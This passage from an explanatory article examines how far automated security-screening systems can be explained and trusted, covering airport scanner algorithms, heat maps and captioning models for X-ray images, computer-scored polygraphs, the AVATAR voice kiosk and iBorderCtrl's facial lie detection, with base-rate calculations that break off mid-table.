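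If the figures are right, the drop means that about half the pat-downs under the old software depended more on the software version than on what passengers were carrying. The comparison is rough because GAO doesn't state whether the same airports took part in both years. TSA also changed the setting and the rest of the algorithm together, so nobody can tell from the totals how much each contributed. Gould and Wilson say the new version was also meant to increase detection, but they give no detection figures.

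Neither account describes how TSA's supplier built the new algorithm. It may be a learned classifier, a set of written rules or a mixture, and a passenger has no way of finding out. Whatever the method, because the software has been updated, an alarm from 2022 can only be understood with the 2022 version. Today's version might give no alarm on the same scan, but that wouldn't establish that the machine had malfunctioned in 2022.

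### Why the parameters give no reason

An auditor with full access to the baggage detector could repeat every multiplication on the hair dryer scan and get 0.62 again, but this would confirm only that the software ran correctly. Repeating the calculation for the tile truck would also explain the alarm, because each number in it has a known meaning.

The networks that Liang and colleagues tested contained between 10 million and 58 million parameters. Each parameter is used in judging every scan, and its effect depends on the values of the others. The same parameter may help to identify a pistol grip in one bag and the heel of a shoe in the next. An auditor who asks why a parameter is 0.0183 and not 0.02 can learn only that this value, together with all the rest, gave small errors on the training scans. Clancey could at least question the people who had written MYCIN's rules, but an auditor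 has nobody to question about a network's parameters because nobody named or chose them.

An auditor can ask developers about the decisions they made, including which items to scan, how to label them and where to set the threshold. Some learned rules are also readable, such as the two cut-offs from the simulated passport check. Rules are harder to read when the input is an image with hundreds of thousands of pixels and the rule has to work for every way of packing a suitcase.

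Updates also make these systems harder to audit. If technicians change the multiplier in a portal monitor from 5 to 6, anyone can work out which past readings would still have set off an alarm. But retraining a network can change millions of parameters at once, and the only way to find out how its scores have changed is to run the old scans through the new version. A developer who adds scans of shampoo bottles to fix one kind of false alarm might also raise the hair dryer's firearm score from 0.62 to 0.74, even though nobody changed the firearm examples.

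### Boxes and confidence scores

Officers already have one explanation for an alarm, which is the box drawn on the screen. The network was trained to match boxes that people had drawn, so its box predicts where a human labeller would have put one. It doesn't mark the pixels that produced the alarm, and the calculation can use parts of the image outside the box. A network that had learned to recognise laboratory bags rather than the item itself could still draw a neat box around the item.

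Boxes are still useful because they show the officer where to look. In baggage screening, the officer also sees the image underneath and can often recognise a hair dryer at a glance. A body scanner displays a generic figure instead, so the officer cannot identify the object from the screen.

A confidence score looks more informative than it is. In a detector with four threat categories and a fifth for "nothing", the last layer produces five raw numbers, and a common way to turn them into scores is to raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divide by the total. Suppose the hair dryer's raw numbers are 2.0 for firearm, 1.2 for nothing and −0.9 for each of the other three. Then

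firearm score = e^2.0 ÷ (e^2.0 + e^1.2 + 3 × e^−0.9) ≈ 0.62

This arithmetic makes the five scores add up to 1, but it does not ensure that 62 percent of the items with this score are firearms. The network was trained on a collection in which every bag contained a threat, whereas Liang and colleagues mention that TSA found 4,239 firearms in carry-on bags in all of 2018. At a real checkpoint, the proportion of firearms among items scoring 0.62 could be tiny. To find out, someone would have to collect boxes with scores near that value from ordinary traffic and count how many contained firearms.

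If an agency kept the score, a reviewer could tell whether it was just above the alarm threshold or far above it, but not which features of the hair dryer made the system mistake it for a gun.

### Heat maps

A heat map is meant to supply that hint. It colours the image according to how much each part contributed to the output. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) gives the formula for a basic version, the gradient map. If f is the network's output for a category and x is the image, the map is

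E = ∇f(x)

For each pixel, the software calculates how much the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. It gives pixels with a large effect a strong colour.

The map is computed from the network's own parameters, which is an advantage over an explanation that someone makes up afterwards. But it shows only how tiny changes to the pixels would affect the score, and this can mislead. For example, a hypothetical detector might compute its score by adding the values of two pixels and capping the total at 1. If both pixels have the value 1, the score is 1, and a tiny change to either pixel doesn't affect it. The gradient is therefore zero at both pixels, and the map is blank there even though they alone determine the score.

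Another method covers parts of the image one at a time, runs the network again and records how much the score falls. This comes closer to what people mean by a cause, but it requires many runs, and the result depends on the size of the covered patch and what the software fills it with.

The evidence on how well these maps work comes mainly from outside security screening. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) distinguishes faithful maps, which highlight the features that determined the output, from plausible maps, which fit the way people think. According to the paper, methods designed for classifying whole images produce one map per category, so two bottles in a picture share a single "bottle" map even if only one of them triggered a detection. The paper also finds existing methods for object detectors seriously lacking in both faithfulness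 and plausibility, because the gradient maps are too coarse and the maps made by covering patches of the image are too scattered.

In medicine, *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) warns that some heat maps highlight regions that appear irrelevant. A doctor can't tell from the map alone whether it is wrong about the network or the network really does rely on something irrelevant. A map that highlights the expected object is not much safer, since people tend to accept an explanation that matches what they already believe.

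Heat maps would probably be harder to interpret on X-ray images than on photographs. A highlighted patch in a photograph usually shows one surface, but in a baggage scan it may contain a hair dryer, a belt and the suitcase lining, one behind another. The heat map would show an officer where the network's output was sensitive, but not which of the three objects was responsible. Before relying on heat maps at a checkpoint, an agency would want to test them on its own scans by covering the highlighted region and checking that the alarm goes away.

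### Sentences written by a model

The newest kind of explanation is a description in words. A vision-language model converts an image into a long list of numbers and feeds them to a language model along with a question. It then generates an answer one word at a time, choosing each word based on the image and the words so far. In some of these systems, the model also generates the coordinates of the box around a detected object as text.

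General-purpose models did badly at interpreting baggage scans at first. Velayudhan and colleagues showed two scans to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and neither model mentioned the threat in either scan. LLaVA-NeXT, an openly available model, described the scans as medical images. This is weak evidence because there were only two scans, chosen by the developers of a competing system, but larger tests followed.

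In *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025), Peng, Tao and colleagues wrote 1,594 questions about pairs of scans showing a bag from above and from the side. GPT-4o answered 47.0 percent correctly, OpenAI's o3 49.3 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.6 percent and the team's specialised model 65.4 percent. In June 2026, Wen and colleagues reported that their X-ray model scored 72.8 percent on a different set of more than 40,000 questions, compared with 56.9 percent for the best general model they tested.

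The general models in both tests date from 2025 or earlier, so neither result shows how well a current one would do. The specialised models' scores also need some caution, because each team's model did best on a test that the team designed or helped assemble. STING-BEE, for example, got 52.8 percent on its developers' questions, 47.8 percent on those used by Wen and colleagues, and 23.8 percent on the two-view questions, which it was not built for. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that their model makes significant errors in locating items when several look alike.

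A sentence may describe a bag correctly without explaining the alarm. Velayudhan and colleagues based their training captions on a record of how they had packed each bag, including the item, its position and what lay on top of it. Training on such captions rewards a model for describing luggage but not for describing its own calculation, so "there is a firearm beside the laptop" is best read as a second prediction about the bag.

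Some models produce text that looks like reasoning. The model built by Peng and colleagues describes the top view, then the side view, and then states a conclusion. Another language model wrote the original training examples of this text from a prompt that already contained the labelled items and their positions. The examples therefore teach the model what a good justification looks like when the answer is known in advance.

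Training on these notes raised accuracy from 57.3 to 65.4 percent when both views were available, so writing them seems to help the model reach the right answer. Its conclusion could still rest on something the notes leave out. A more direct test would be to alter the notes and see whether the conclusion changes.

Wen and colleagues scored their model's descriptions by how many words and phrases they shared with reference captions. This is a reasonable way to assess a description of a bag, but it tests only whether the description is plausible, in the sense used for heat maps. A description could match its caption perfectly even if the model had raised the alarm because of an unusual zip.

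*Falcon* (Michael, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) describes software that ties the sentence more closely to the judgement. The software first estimates which items on a short list are present, how they relate to one another and how risky the whole scene is, then passes these estimates to the language model, which writes the sentence. An auditor could read the estimates and check whether the sentence agreed with them, which is more than most systems allow. However, the estimates come from a neural network and don't explain why the software judged an item to be present. The language model also receives the image features directly and could base its sentence on those.

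A technique from the same project could provide a better check. To produce more training and test images, Michael and colleagues covered chosen items in real scans with background taken from the same scan. An auditor could do this with a disputed alarm. If the sentence gives the hair dryer as the cause, the auditor could cover the hair dryer and run the same version of the software again. If the score stays at 0.62, the sentence was wrong about the cause or at least incomplete. If the score falls, the hair dryer probably mattered. However, the covered patch can itself change the score if it looks unusual, so the auditor would want to cover a few other parts of the bag for comparison.

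## Systems that judge whether a person is truthful

An officer can check a firearm alarm by opening the suitcase, but an alarm about a lie is harder to resolve. If a traveller says she is visiting her sister and the software rates the answer as deceptive, searching her bags won't establish whether it is true. Often, neither the officer nor the developer ever learns whether the alarm was right.

Deception-detection systems rate truthfulness from a person's voice, face, eyes or bodily reactions. Their sensors measure sweat, pitch or blinking rather than lying itself, and the software infers a lie from these measurements. This inference can be wrong even when the sensors work perfectly well, because honest people may also sweat when they are nervous, hot or ill.

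### Scoring polygraph charts by computer

The polygraph is the best-known system of this kind. It records breathing at the chest and abdomen, a cardiovascular signal, and the electrical properties of the skin, which change with sweating. An examiner asks "relevant" questions about the matter under investigation and "control" questions for comparison, usually asking the full set several times. The theory is that a liar reacts more strongly to the relevant questions.

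Examiners originally judged polygraph charts by eye, and many now use software. *Computerized Scoring of Polygraph Data*, an appendix to a 2003 National Research Council report, reviews two programs in detail. The Computerized Polygraph System (CPS) grew out of psychology research at the University of Utah, and PolyScore came from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University.

CPS imitates a careful human scorer. The version that the council's committee reviewed used three features: the size of the skin response, the rise in the baseline of the cardiovascular trace, and the length of the line that the breathing trace draws, which gets shorter when someone breathes less deeply. The program expresses each response on the person's own scale:

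standardised response = (response − person's average) ÷ person's standard deviation

Suppose a woman's skin responses average 4 units over the whole test, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Her responses to the relevant questions average 6, which is 0.8 standard deviations above her overall average, and her responses to the control questions average 2, which is 0.8 below it. The gap is therefore 1.6 standard deviations. The program multiplies the gap for each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In the version the developers published in 1988, the skin response had a weight of 0.77, nearly twice that of any other feature.

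CPS then turns the score into a probability with Bayes' theorem. If L is how common such a score is among liars in the developers' data, T is how common it is among truthful people, and p is the share of liars assumed in advance, then

P(deceptive) = L × p ÷ (L × p + T × (1 − p))

The developers set p at 0.5. If the woman's score is three times as common among liars as among truthful people, her probability of deception is 75 percent and her probability of being truthful is 25 percent. CPS labels people deceptive when their probability of being truthful is below 30 percent, so she fails. But if only 1 in 100 of the people tested is lying, the same score gives a probability of deception of about 3 percent. Her probability of being truthful is then about 97 percent, and CPS labels people truthful above 70 percent, so she passes.

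An auditor could rerun this calculation by hand, as with the tile truck, see the 0.5 and object to it. But CPS has no automatic way to remove distortions, such as those from a subject shifting in the chair, so examiners edit the charts themselves before the program scores them. The auditor would also need a record of those edits.

PolyScore is much harder to examine. Its developers started with a pool of candidate features, about 10,000 for version 5.1, and narrowed it to 22, which they fed into a neural network. They had 1,488 cases and relied heavily on statistical significance to select the features, which is a weak filter for a pool that size. If all 10,000 features were noise, a test that passes 1 in 20 by chance would still pass about 500.

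The committee's own analysis of several hundred real polygraphs suggested that, with enough features, it is easy to build an algorithm that appears to separate liars from truthful people perfectly. Such algorithms have often fitted chance patterns in one collection of charts, and they do much worse on others. The laboratory had set aside a quarter of its cases as a check, but the committee thought this addressed only part of the concern.

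The committee could not investigate further because the laboratory, which called the algorithms proprietary, would not tell it which 22 features the program used or explain in detail how they were chosen. Details of newer versions of both programs were also withheld. An early PolyScore list of five features and their weights is public, but only because the developers had included it in a patent. The committee was conducting a national review of the polygraph, so a person who has failed a PolyScore test is unlikely to be told more than it was.

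Developers also need to know who was lying in the cases they use to train the software. Some of PolyScore's cases came from suspects who had confessed or pleaded guilty. Others were labelled truthful because two or more examiners had agreed that the subject was truthful, a standard the committee refused to accept. Software trained on such cases learns partly to agree with examiners. Confessions are better evidence, but they also bias the data, because a suspect who does badly on the test is more likely to face hard questioning and confess, while a liar who beats the test may never be recorded as a liar.

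The nearest thing to an independent comparison that the National Academies committee found was a study from 2000, in which the developers of five programs scored the same 97 criminal cases without knowing the answers:

| Program | Truthful people called deceptive (of 41) | Deceptive people called truthful (of 56) | No clear result (of all 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | 3 | 4 | 21 |
| PolyScore | 7 | 1 | 14 |
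| AXCON | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Chart Analysis | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Identifi | 8 | 1 | 17 |

Four of the five programs wrongly classified 7 to 9 of the 41 truthful people as deceptive. All five made that mistake about the same three people. Better scoring might not have helped those three, because any method that compares relevant and control questions would probably have scored their charts as deceptive. The cases as a whole were probably easy, since the original examiner had judged most of them correctly and confessions supported the results. The committee concluded that nobody had done a proper independent evaluation of computer scoring, either for criminal cases or for security screening.

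### Voices at the Nogales border post

The AVATAR kiosk needs no electrodes and was meant to fit into an office routine. Customs and Border Protection had a backlog of applicants for its trusted-traveller programme, and each officer could interview only 8 to 10 people a day. According to Nunamaker and colleagues, the University of Arizona team had about six weeks to adapt a laboratory prototype for the first trial. The team reworded the officers' standard questions to have yes-or-no answers, because the speech recognition could reliably pick out only the words "yes", "no" and "repeat".

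The team used only voice data, although other sensors were available. Voice was the easiest to integrate and had given good results in earlier studies. The kiosk also had an eye tracker, but it stayed off because it needed either applicants of similar height or a height-adjustable kiosk. According to Scientific American, the software measured changes in rate, volume, pitch and intonation. A pause might mean that the speaker was making something up, and an inflection might mean uncertainty. Most answers were a single short word, so the software must have had little speech to analyse.

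Comparing each answer only with the applicant's own baseline was sensible, because it avoids flagging someone for being nervous throughout. But it doesn't help a person who gets nervous at one question. Even an honest applicant is likely to sound different when answering "Have you ever used illegal drugs?" than when answering "Do you live at the address you listed on your application?"

The first trial covered 134 applicants and the second 124, although the researchers had hoped for more than 1,000 in the second. The kiosk had to share a working office, so only one officer could use it on any given day. The middle colour was orange in the first trial and yellow in the second. The answers came out as follows, with a row for a calculation explained below:

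| | Green | Orange or yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| Second trial | 61% | 35% | 4% |
| Illustrative chance model | 65% | 30% | 5% |

These shares look reasonable, with most answers normal, a fair number worth a follow-up question and a few that stand out. Nunamaker and colleagues compared the colour ratings given to US citizens, Mexican citizens and others, found no statistical difference, and concluded that the ratings showed no bias by citizenship. They also found no difference between interviews in English and Spanish in the second trial.

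### What chance alone would produce

The researchers published neither the number of voice measures nor the deviation that counted as an anomaly, so the chance model needs assumptions. Suppose the software takes three independent measures of each answer, and each varies at random around the speaker's norm in a bell curve. It flags a measure that strays more than 1.5 standard deviations in either direction, which happens by luck about 13.4 percent of the time. Under the Nogales colour rule,

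green: 0.866 × 0.866 × 0.866 ≈ 65%

orange: 3 × 0.134 × 0.866 × 0.866 ≈ 30%

red: the remaining 5%

Nobody in this example is lying and the voice carries no information, yet the colours are almost exactly the same as they were at Nogales.

Other assumptions would give other shares. With a cut-off of 2 standard deviations, for example, only about 13 percent of answers would get a flag. The calculation shows that noise could have produced the real flags, not that it did. But that possibility is enough to mean that the shares aren't evidence that the flags had anything to do with deception, uncertainty or even stress. The finding on citizenship has the same weakness, because a kiosk that flagged answers at random would also treat Americans and Mexicans alike.

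Chance is a poor explanation, however, for the interview with 16 flags in 21 answers. If each answer had an independent 39 percent chance of a flag, the overall share in the second trial, about one in 1,700 interviews of that length would reach 16 flags. The trial had only 124 interviews, averaging about 13 answers each. Something about that speaker, microphone or baseline was probably unusual.

It could have been a lie, but a technical cause seems at least as likely. Suppose the applicant leaned towards the microphone for his first few answers, the software built its baseline from them, and he then sat back. Every later answer would be quieter than that baseline, and the kiosk would flag them. The observers' notes make this plausible. Staff had to recalibrate the microphone several times in the first trial, and in the second the observers wanted its sensitivity to adjust to how loudly each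 person spoke. The recording and the baseline values would probably settle the question in minutes, but CBP had kept neither.

The officers were poorly placed to catch such errors. To protect applicants' privacy, the tablet showed them interpretations, such as that the applicant sounded uncertain, without the underlying measurements. They had no formal training on the system, and one officer took "voice quality" to mean how well the microphone had picked up the answer. An officer who understood it that way would treat a flag as a reason to distrust the equipment, when the designers meant it as a reason to question the applicant. Some officers didn't know the tablet application existed, and others may have ignored the voice results because they had learned to look for different signs of lying.

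### The developers' claims for AVATAR

Nunamaker and colleagues did not test the accuracy of the flags in the Nogales trials, citing limits on time and money. Accuracy would have been hard to measure there anyway, because the applicants had already passed background checks, few failed the interview, and nobody had an independent way to learn which of them had lied. Yet in their original proposal for the trials, the team stated as fact that the kiosk can detect signs of deception and malicious intent that human senses miss.

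Evidence for that kind of claim comes from staged studies, in which the researchers know who is lying because they assigned people to lie. The simulated passport check described earlier had four imposters. The largest AVATAR study covered here with a published setting was a mock customs interview at an airport in Ottawa. *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018) describes the study and comes from San Diego State University, which Aaron Elkins, one of the developers, had joined. Half of the 82 volunteers tried to carry through a package of pretend drugs. The kiosk asked 17 questions while showing icons of guns, other weapons, explosives and drugs in the corners of its screen. Eye tracking worked best, because the smugglers tended to avoid looking at the drug icon.

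SDSU gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for the study, but quotes Elkins as saying that the system is "fully ready for implementation". Even excellent results would not validate the Nogales flags, because the sensor that did best in Ottawa was not turned on in Nogales. The Ottawa volunteers also knew which icon matched their secret, whereas a real traveller may be hiding something that none of the icons represents. Elkins says that different methods work better in different settings and that there is "no Pinocchio's nose". If so, an agency needs new evidence for each new combination of sensor, question and population.

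The developers also described the kiosk's purpose differently in 2012 and 2018. At Nogales in 2012, Elkins said it was not designed to indicate that anyone was lying. Six years later, his university called it a lie detector and he was recommending it for finding smugglers, fugitives and terrorists. The earlier description is easier to defend, because a flag that means only "this answer sounded different" can be correct even when the person is honest. But an officer who sees a red answer on the screen may take it as a sign of lying.

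### How iBorderCtrl scores a face

The European project iBorderCtrl, which received about 4.5 million euros from the EU, aimed to judge from travellers' faces whether they were telling the truth. Travellers were to answer an on-screen border guard's questions at home, in front of a webcam, before they set out. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes the lie-detection component, which uses an older system called Silent Talker, developed at Manchester Metropolitan University.

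One set of neural networks in the software finds the head and eyes in each video frame. Another classifies the state of each, such as whether the left eye is closed or half closed. The software then summarises one second of video (30 frames) as 38 numbers, which the developers call channels. They cover the eyes, the face, the angle of the head and a few other things. A final neural network turns the channels into a score between −1 for truthful and +1 for deceptive.

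The score for an answer is the average over its usable seconds:

answer score = sum of the one-second scores ÷ number of usable seconds

At +0.05 or above, the answer counts as deceptive. At −0.05 or below, it counts as truthful, and anything in between is unknown. Suppose a traveller takes four seconds to answer and the seconds score +0.6, −0.5, +0.3 and −0.1. The average is +0.075, so the system judges that she lied. Now suppose she glanced away during the third second and the software lost sight of one eye. It discards that second because it needs the face and both eyes, the average of the other three is 0, and the verdict changes to unknown. (The scores are invented, but the rule and cut-offs are the developers' own.)

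The averaging and the cut-offs are as easy to follow as a portal monitor's threshold, but a neural network produces the +0.6, which is as hard to explain as the firearm score given to the hair dryer.

### Thirty-two people and a suitcase

To get examples of lying, the developers asked 32 volunteers to pack a suitcase and then answer 13 questions, spoken in a synthesised voice over a still picture of a border guard. The questions included "What is your family name?" and "What is in your case?" Fifteen volunteers packed harmless things and answered as themselves. The other 17 received a false identity and a made-up relative, and hid a pretend biological agent, soap powder standing in for drugs, or forbidden seeds in a perfume box, depending on their group.

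The interviews gave more than 86,000 one-second examples. In their first test, the developers mixed everyone's examples together, trained the network on most of them and tested it on the rest. It was right about 97 percent of the time. But each person's examples appeared in both the training and the test data, so the network could succeed by recognising someone's face or habits and linking them to that person's group.

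The second test was much fairer. The developers left out one truthful and one deceptive person, trained the system on the other 30, and tested it on that pair. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs. Average accuracy was 75.55 percent for the truthful people and 73.66 percent for the deceptive ones. These results are the source of the "75 percent" accuracy usually cited for iBorderCtrl.

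Scores varied widely from person to person. The network scored 100 percent on five of the nine deceptive people and 10 percent on another, and from 38 to 100 percent on the truthful people. If the nine deceptive results are treated as a random sample, a rough 95 percent range for the true average is about 47 to nearly 100 percent, so the system may be no better than chance at catching liars. The range for truthful people is about 57 to 94 percent. The developers also tuned the cut-offs by hand on data from the suitcase experiment, so even the people they left out of training may have influenced the result.

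Another problem is that women made up 7 of the 17 deceptive volunteers but only 3 of the 15 truthful ones. A rule based only on gender, which classified every woman as deceptive and every man as truthful, would have been right about 19 of the 32 people, or 59 percent. According to *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019), one of the 38 channels encodes the person's gender, so the network may have been able to use such a rule.

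The results from the nine test pairs are consistent with the suspicion that the network relied on gender. Average accuracy was 87 percent for the deceptive women and 57 percent for the deceptive men, but 80 percent for the truthful men and 38 percent for the only truthful woman. With so few people, this pattern could easily be a coincidence, and nobody has shown that gender caused it. The developers could have checked by removing the gender channel and running the test again. They acknowledged that the uneven mix of gender and ethnicity might have affected performance, and they described the work as a first stage with too little data.

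### The dispute over whether lying shows

Critics of iBorderCtrl doubt that more data would help. According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, the system assumes that a traveller with criminal intentions has to lie, that the lie produces an emotional state, that the state shows in the face, and that the software can measure it. Each assumption can fail separately. For example, a smuggler might answer every question truthfully because nobody asks the right one, and an honest refugee might be terrified. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also point out that liars and truthful people do similar emotional work when something important depends on being believed, since both are trying to look honest.

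The research reviewed here is mostly discouraging. A 2003 analysis by DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible cues to deception and found most of them unreliable. Another study found that a computerised voice stress analyser correctly identified only 15 percent of deceptive subjects on average. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tried a different voice product for three years, at a cost of £2.4 million, and concluded that it was not useful. *Unobtrusive deception detection*, a book chapter that introduces computer methods for the task, acknowledges that software has no universal signal to look for, because liars behave differently in different situations.

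O'Shea and colleagues knew about this evidence and cite some of it. They dismiss voice stress analysis as no better than chance, and they regard most research on facial micro-expressions as too weak to justify using them at a border. Micro-expressions are very brief, involuntary expressions of emotion, which the psychologist Paul Ekman argued can give liars away. They are also lukewarm about avatars that analyse the voice for signs of arousal. They report that in a 2016 research challenge using recordings of deceptive speech from the University of Arizona, the techniques they sampled scored about 67 percent on a measure that gives liars and truth-tellers equal weight, so guessing would score 50 percent.

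Silent Talker's defenders agree that no single feature is a good indicator of lying, but say the system doesn't depend on one, or on Ekman being right. The network detects combinations of many tiny movements over time, such as an eye going from half open to closed, and learns from examples which combinations matter. They argue that a psychologist's mistaken theory about averted gaze can't affect its judgements, because nobody built that theory into it.

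Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik object that a camera running at 30 frames per second is too slow to capture micro-expressions, which last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second. The shortest would fill about one frame, and researchers who study them typically film at 200 frames per second. This objection matters less if the software tracks ordinary blinks and head turns. But different people would still have to show something in common when they lie, or a network trained on 30 people would have learned nothing it could apply to the next person.

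Giving up the theory also makes judgements harder to review and contest. With a theory, a reviewer could accept or reject a particular judgement by checking whether the expected sign was there and whether something else had caused it. Without one, the only reason to believe the verdict is that similar verdicts were right in tests, and the tests consist of nine pairs of volunteers. A traveller might be able to explain a long pause or a flushed face, but she can't explain a combination of 38 numbers that nobody can describe to her.

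In *Borderline decisions?*, Minkin and Brandner (2024) find that psychologists disagree widely about what micro-expressions show, with some holding that they reveal suppressed emotion rather than deceit. But they argue that a system based on a disputed theory could still be justified if it were accurate enough. A tool that advises officers, in their view, must do better than human experts. iBorderCtrl's accuracy figures are higher than the roughly 54 percent that untrained people achieve when distinguishing lies from truth, but slightly lower than the 76.7 percent that trained parole officers reached in one study.

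That comparison is rough because the parole officers judged different people telling different lies, and a two-point gap between two small studies means very little. Comparing the software with people is still sound in principle, and it would be easy to do. Border guards could watch the same suitcase interviews as the software, and the developers could report both results.

Published classification rates differ even for the older system, Silent Talker. O'Shea and colleagues give 74 to 87 percent for its first experiments, while Minkin and Brandner give 63 to 70 percent for the same 2006 study. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) puts the original approach at 43 to 54 percent, no better than human judgement. The differences may come from which experimental conditions each author counted, but an agency's impression of the technology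 would depend heavily on which paper it relied on.

### At the border and afterwards

The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* describes a reporter's iBorderCtrl interview before she crossed from Serbia into Hungary in 2019. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system judged four of the answers false and gave her 48 points out of 100. The Hungarian officer told her the result called for further checks but didn't carry them out.

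This result is roughly what the developers' own figures predict, although the headline presents it as a malfunction. If the system is right about truthful people 75.55 percent of the time, and the same rate applies to each answer, an honest traveller should expect about four false results in 16. If the errors were also independent, only about 1 honest traveller in 90 would complete the interview without one. In practice the errors would probably cluster, with some people passing easily and others failing repeatedly, as in the suitcase test. Whether a traveller counts as a risk then depends on how many suspicious answers are allowed, another threshold that somebody has to choose.

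Official accounts of these trials differ from the reporter's. In *Parliamentary question* (2020), a written answer to a member of the European Parliament, the European Commission said that according to the project, the tests had involved only its own staff, and that iBorderCtrl had never planned to pilot a working system. This is hard to reconcile with the journalist's score from a Hungarian border crossing. The field test results would help resolve this, but Minkin and Brandner noted in 2024 that the project had not published them. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, had asked for their release, according to Airport Technology. A dispute over the project's documents went to court.

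Three of the iBorderCtrl developers and other researchers published a further study of automated deception detection, *Deception in the eyes of deceiver* (Khan, Crockett and colleagues, 2021). The EU also funded TRESSPASS, a project on matching border checks to the risk each traveller poses, which ended in 2022. The project listed behaviour analysis among the technologies that might bring significant benefits, but did not commit itself to lie detection. It expected to apply lessons from iBorderCtrl in its pilot on the Polish border.

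By May 2026 the same approach had appeared in recruitment. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* claims, in its full title, that software can do this from facial expressions and head movements "much more correctly than human interviewers". Outperforming interviewers means little if they do about as well as the untrained people in the deception studies. Job applicants and travellers also have different things to hide and different reasons to be nervous, so a border agency couldn't adopt such a model based on that result. It would have to test the software on travellers whose honesty had been established independently, which neither the Nogales trials nor the published work on iBorderCtrl managed to do.

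## What test results show about accuracy

Developers of lie detectors rarely know whether a real traveller was lying. Baggage scanners are easier to test because testers know which suitcases they hid explosives in. A laboratory can scan many bags with and without a threat, then count the misses and false alarms. Governments approve screening equipment largely based on such tests.

### Approval tests

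TSA begins with a detection standard for each kind of machine. According to GAO, the standard lists the items the machine must detect, the minimum detection rate, and the maximum false alarm rate. For explosives, it also specifies the smallest amount the machine must detect and the chemical and physical make-up. Manufacturers develop hardware or software to meet the standard, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests it under controlled conditions at its Transportation Security Laboratory. If the machine passes, TSA certifies it and may then try it at a few airports. For the standards GAO reviewed in 2019, it took two to seven years to get from the standard to equipment in airports.

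In Europe, government laboratories in several countries test equipment against common standards. The European Civil Aviation Conference, an organisation of national aviation authorities, coordinates the tests. It publishes lists of equipment that has passed, but not the detection rates.

The American standards are classified, and the European performance requirements are largely secret. An outsider can therefore learn that a scanner passed, but not what the pass mark was or how far above it the scanner scored. If the pass mark were 90 percent on a test with 100 hidden threats, a scanner that found 91 of them and one that found 99 would both be on the approved list. The weaker scanner's true detection rate might be below 90 percent, since a score of 91 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 84 to 96 percent.

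A laboratory score also depends on the materials used in the test. GAO examined seven sets of tests on explosive materials that TSA and DHS had used to develop the standards. In five, the agencies had not consistently documented key steps, such as how they prepared the samples. Without that information, a later reviewer can't tell whether a new batch of test material matches the old one. TSA has since changed its procedures, and GAO was satisfied with a newer assessment it received in 2022.

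In 2020, TSA began field-testing a scanner that screens small air-cargo parcels using imaging similar to a medical CT scan. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* (2021) found that TSA had not followed key practices for designing and evaluating such a test, so TSA could not be sure that the scanner met the detection requirements.

### One threat among two million passengers

Even a machine with an excellent test score will mostly flag harmless people if real threats are rare enough. Suppose that two million passengers pass through body scanners in a day and one of them is carrying a bomb. The scanners detect 95 percent of threats and raise a false alarm for 5 percent of harmless passengers. (These are round numbers for illustration, since the real rates are secret.) On average, the day's results would be:

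| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers with a bomb | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Harmless passengers | about 100,000 | about 1,900,000 |

The chance that a passenger who has set off an alarm is the one with the bomb is

P(threat | alarm) = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 1,999,999) ≈ 1 in 105,000

Better detection would barely change the chance that an alarm is caused by a bomb. Even if the scanners detected every bomb, that chance would be 1 in 100,000. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would raise it much more, but only to about 1 in 10,500.

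Such a scanner is still useful. If officers patted down 100,000 passengers at random, they would have a 5 percent chance of finding the one with the bomb, assuming a pat-down always finds a bomb. Patting down the same number of passengers flagged by the scanner would raise that chance to 95 percent.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each pat-down and the harm it might prevent. If a pat-down costs $5 in staff time and inconvenience, finding a bomb costs about $526,000 in pat-downs on average, far less than a bombing would cost. But that figure assumes one bomber a day, which is unrealistically high. With one every ten years, the pat-downs would cost about $1.9 billion per bomb found, and the case for screening would rest more on deterrence. If people leave their bombs at home because of the scanners, that partly explains the low number of bombers, but nobody can measure the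 effect from the alarm figures.

The same numbers show that an alarm proves little about the person who set it off. Before the scan, this passenger had a 1 in 2 million chance of being the bomber. The alarm multiplied that chance by 19 (the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate), but she is still almost certainly harmless. An officer can reasonably pat her down for two minutes on that evidence, but detaining her for hours would be very hard to justify.

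A second machine adds less evidence than it seems to. If a swab test had the same error rates as the scanner and its errors were unrelated to the scanner's, an alarm from both would raise the chance of a real threat to about 1 in 5,500. The second alarm would add much less if both machines were reacting to the same harmless thing, such as ointment on a medical dressing.

An outsider can set a limit on how much an alarm raises the chance of a threat without knowing the classified detection rate. No machine detects more than 100 percent of threats, so an alarm can multiply that chance by at most 1 divided by the false alarm rate. According to figures TSA gave GAO, about 52 percent of passengers received a pat-down before the 2023 body-scanner update and roughly a quarter did afterwards. If nearly all those pat-downs followed false alarms, an alarm could at most have doubled the chance of a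 threat before the update and roughly quadrupled it afterwards. This is only a rough limit because officers also pat people down for other reasons.

### The same arithmetic for iBorderCtrl

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik made this calculation for iBorderCtrl. They took the accuracy figures from its 32-person test at face value: the system flags 73.66 percent of liars and wrongly flags 24.45 percent of truthful people. Nobody knows how many travellers lie at the border, so they tried several values. If 50 travellers in 1,000 are lying, the system flags about 37 of them and about 232 honest people. Only 13.69 percent of the flagged travellers are liars, or about 1 in 7. (The paper rounds this to 1 in 8.)

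The result depends heavily on the assumed share of liars:

| Share of travellers who lie | Share of flagged travellers who are lying |
|---|---|
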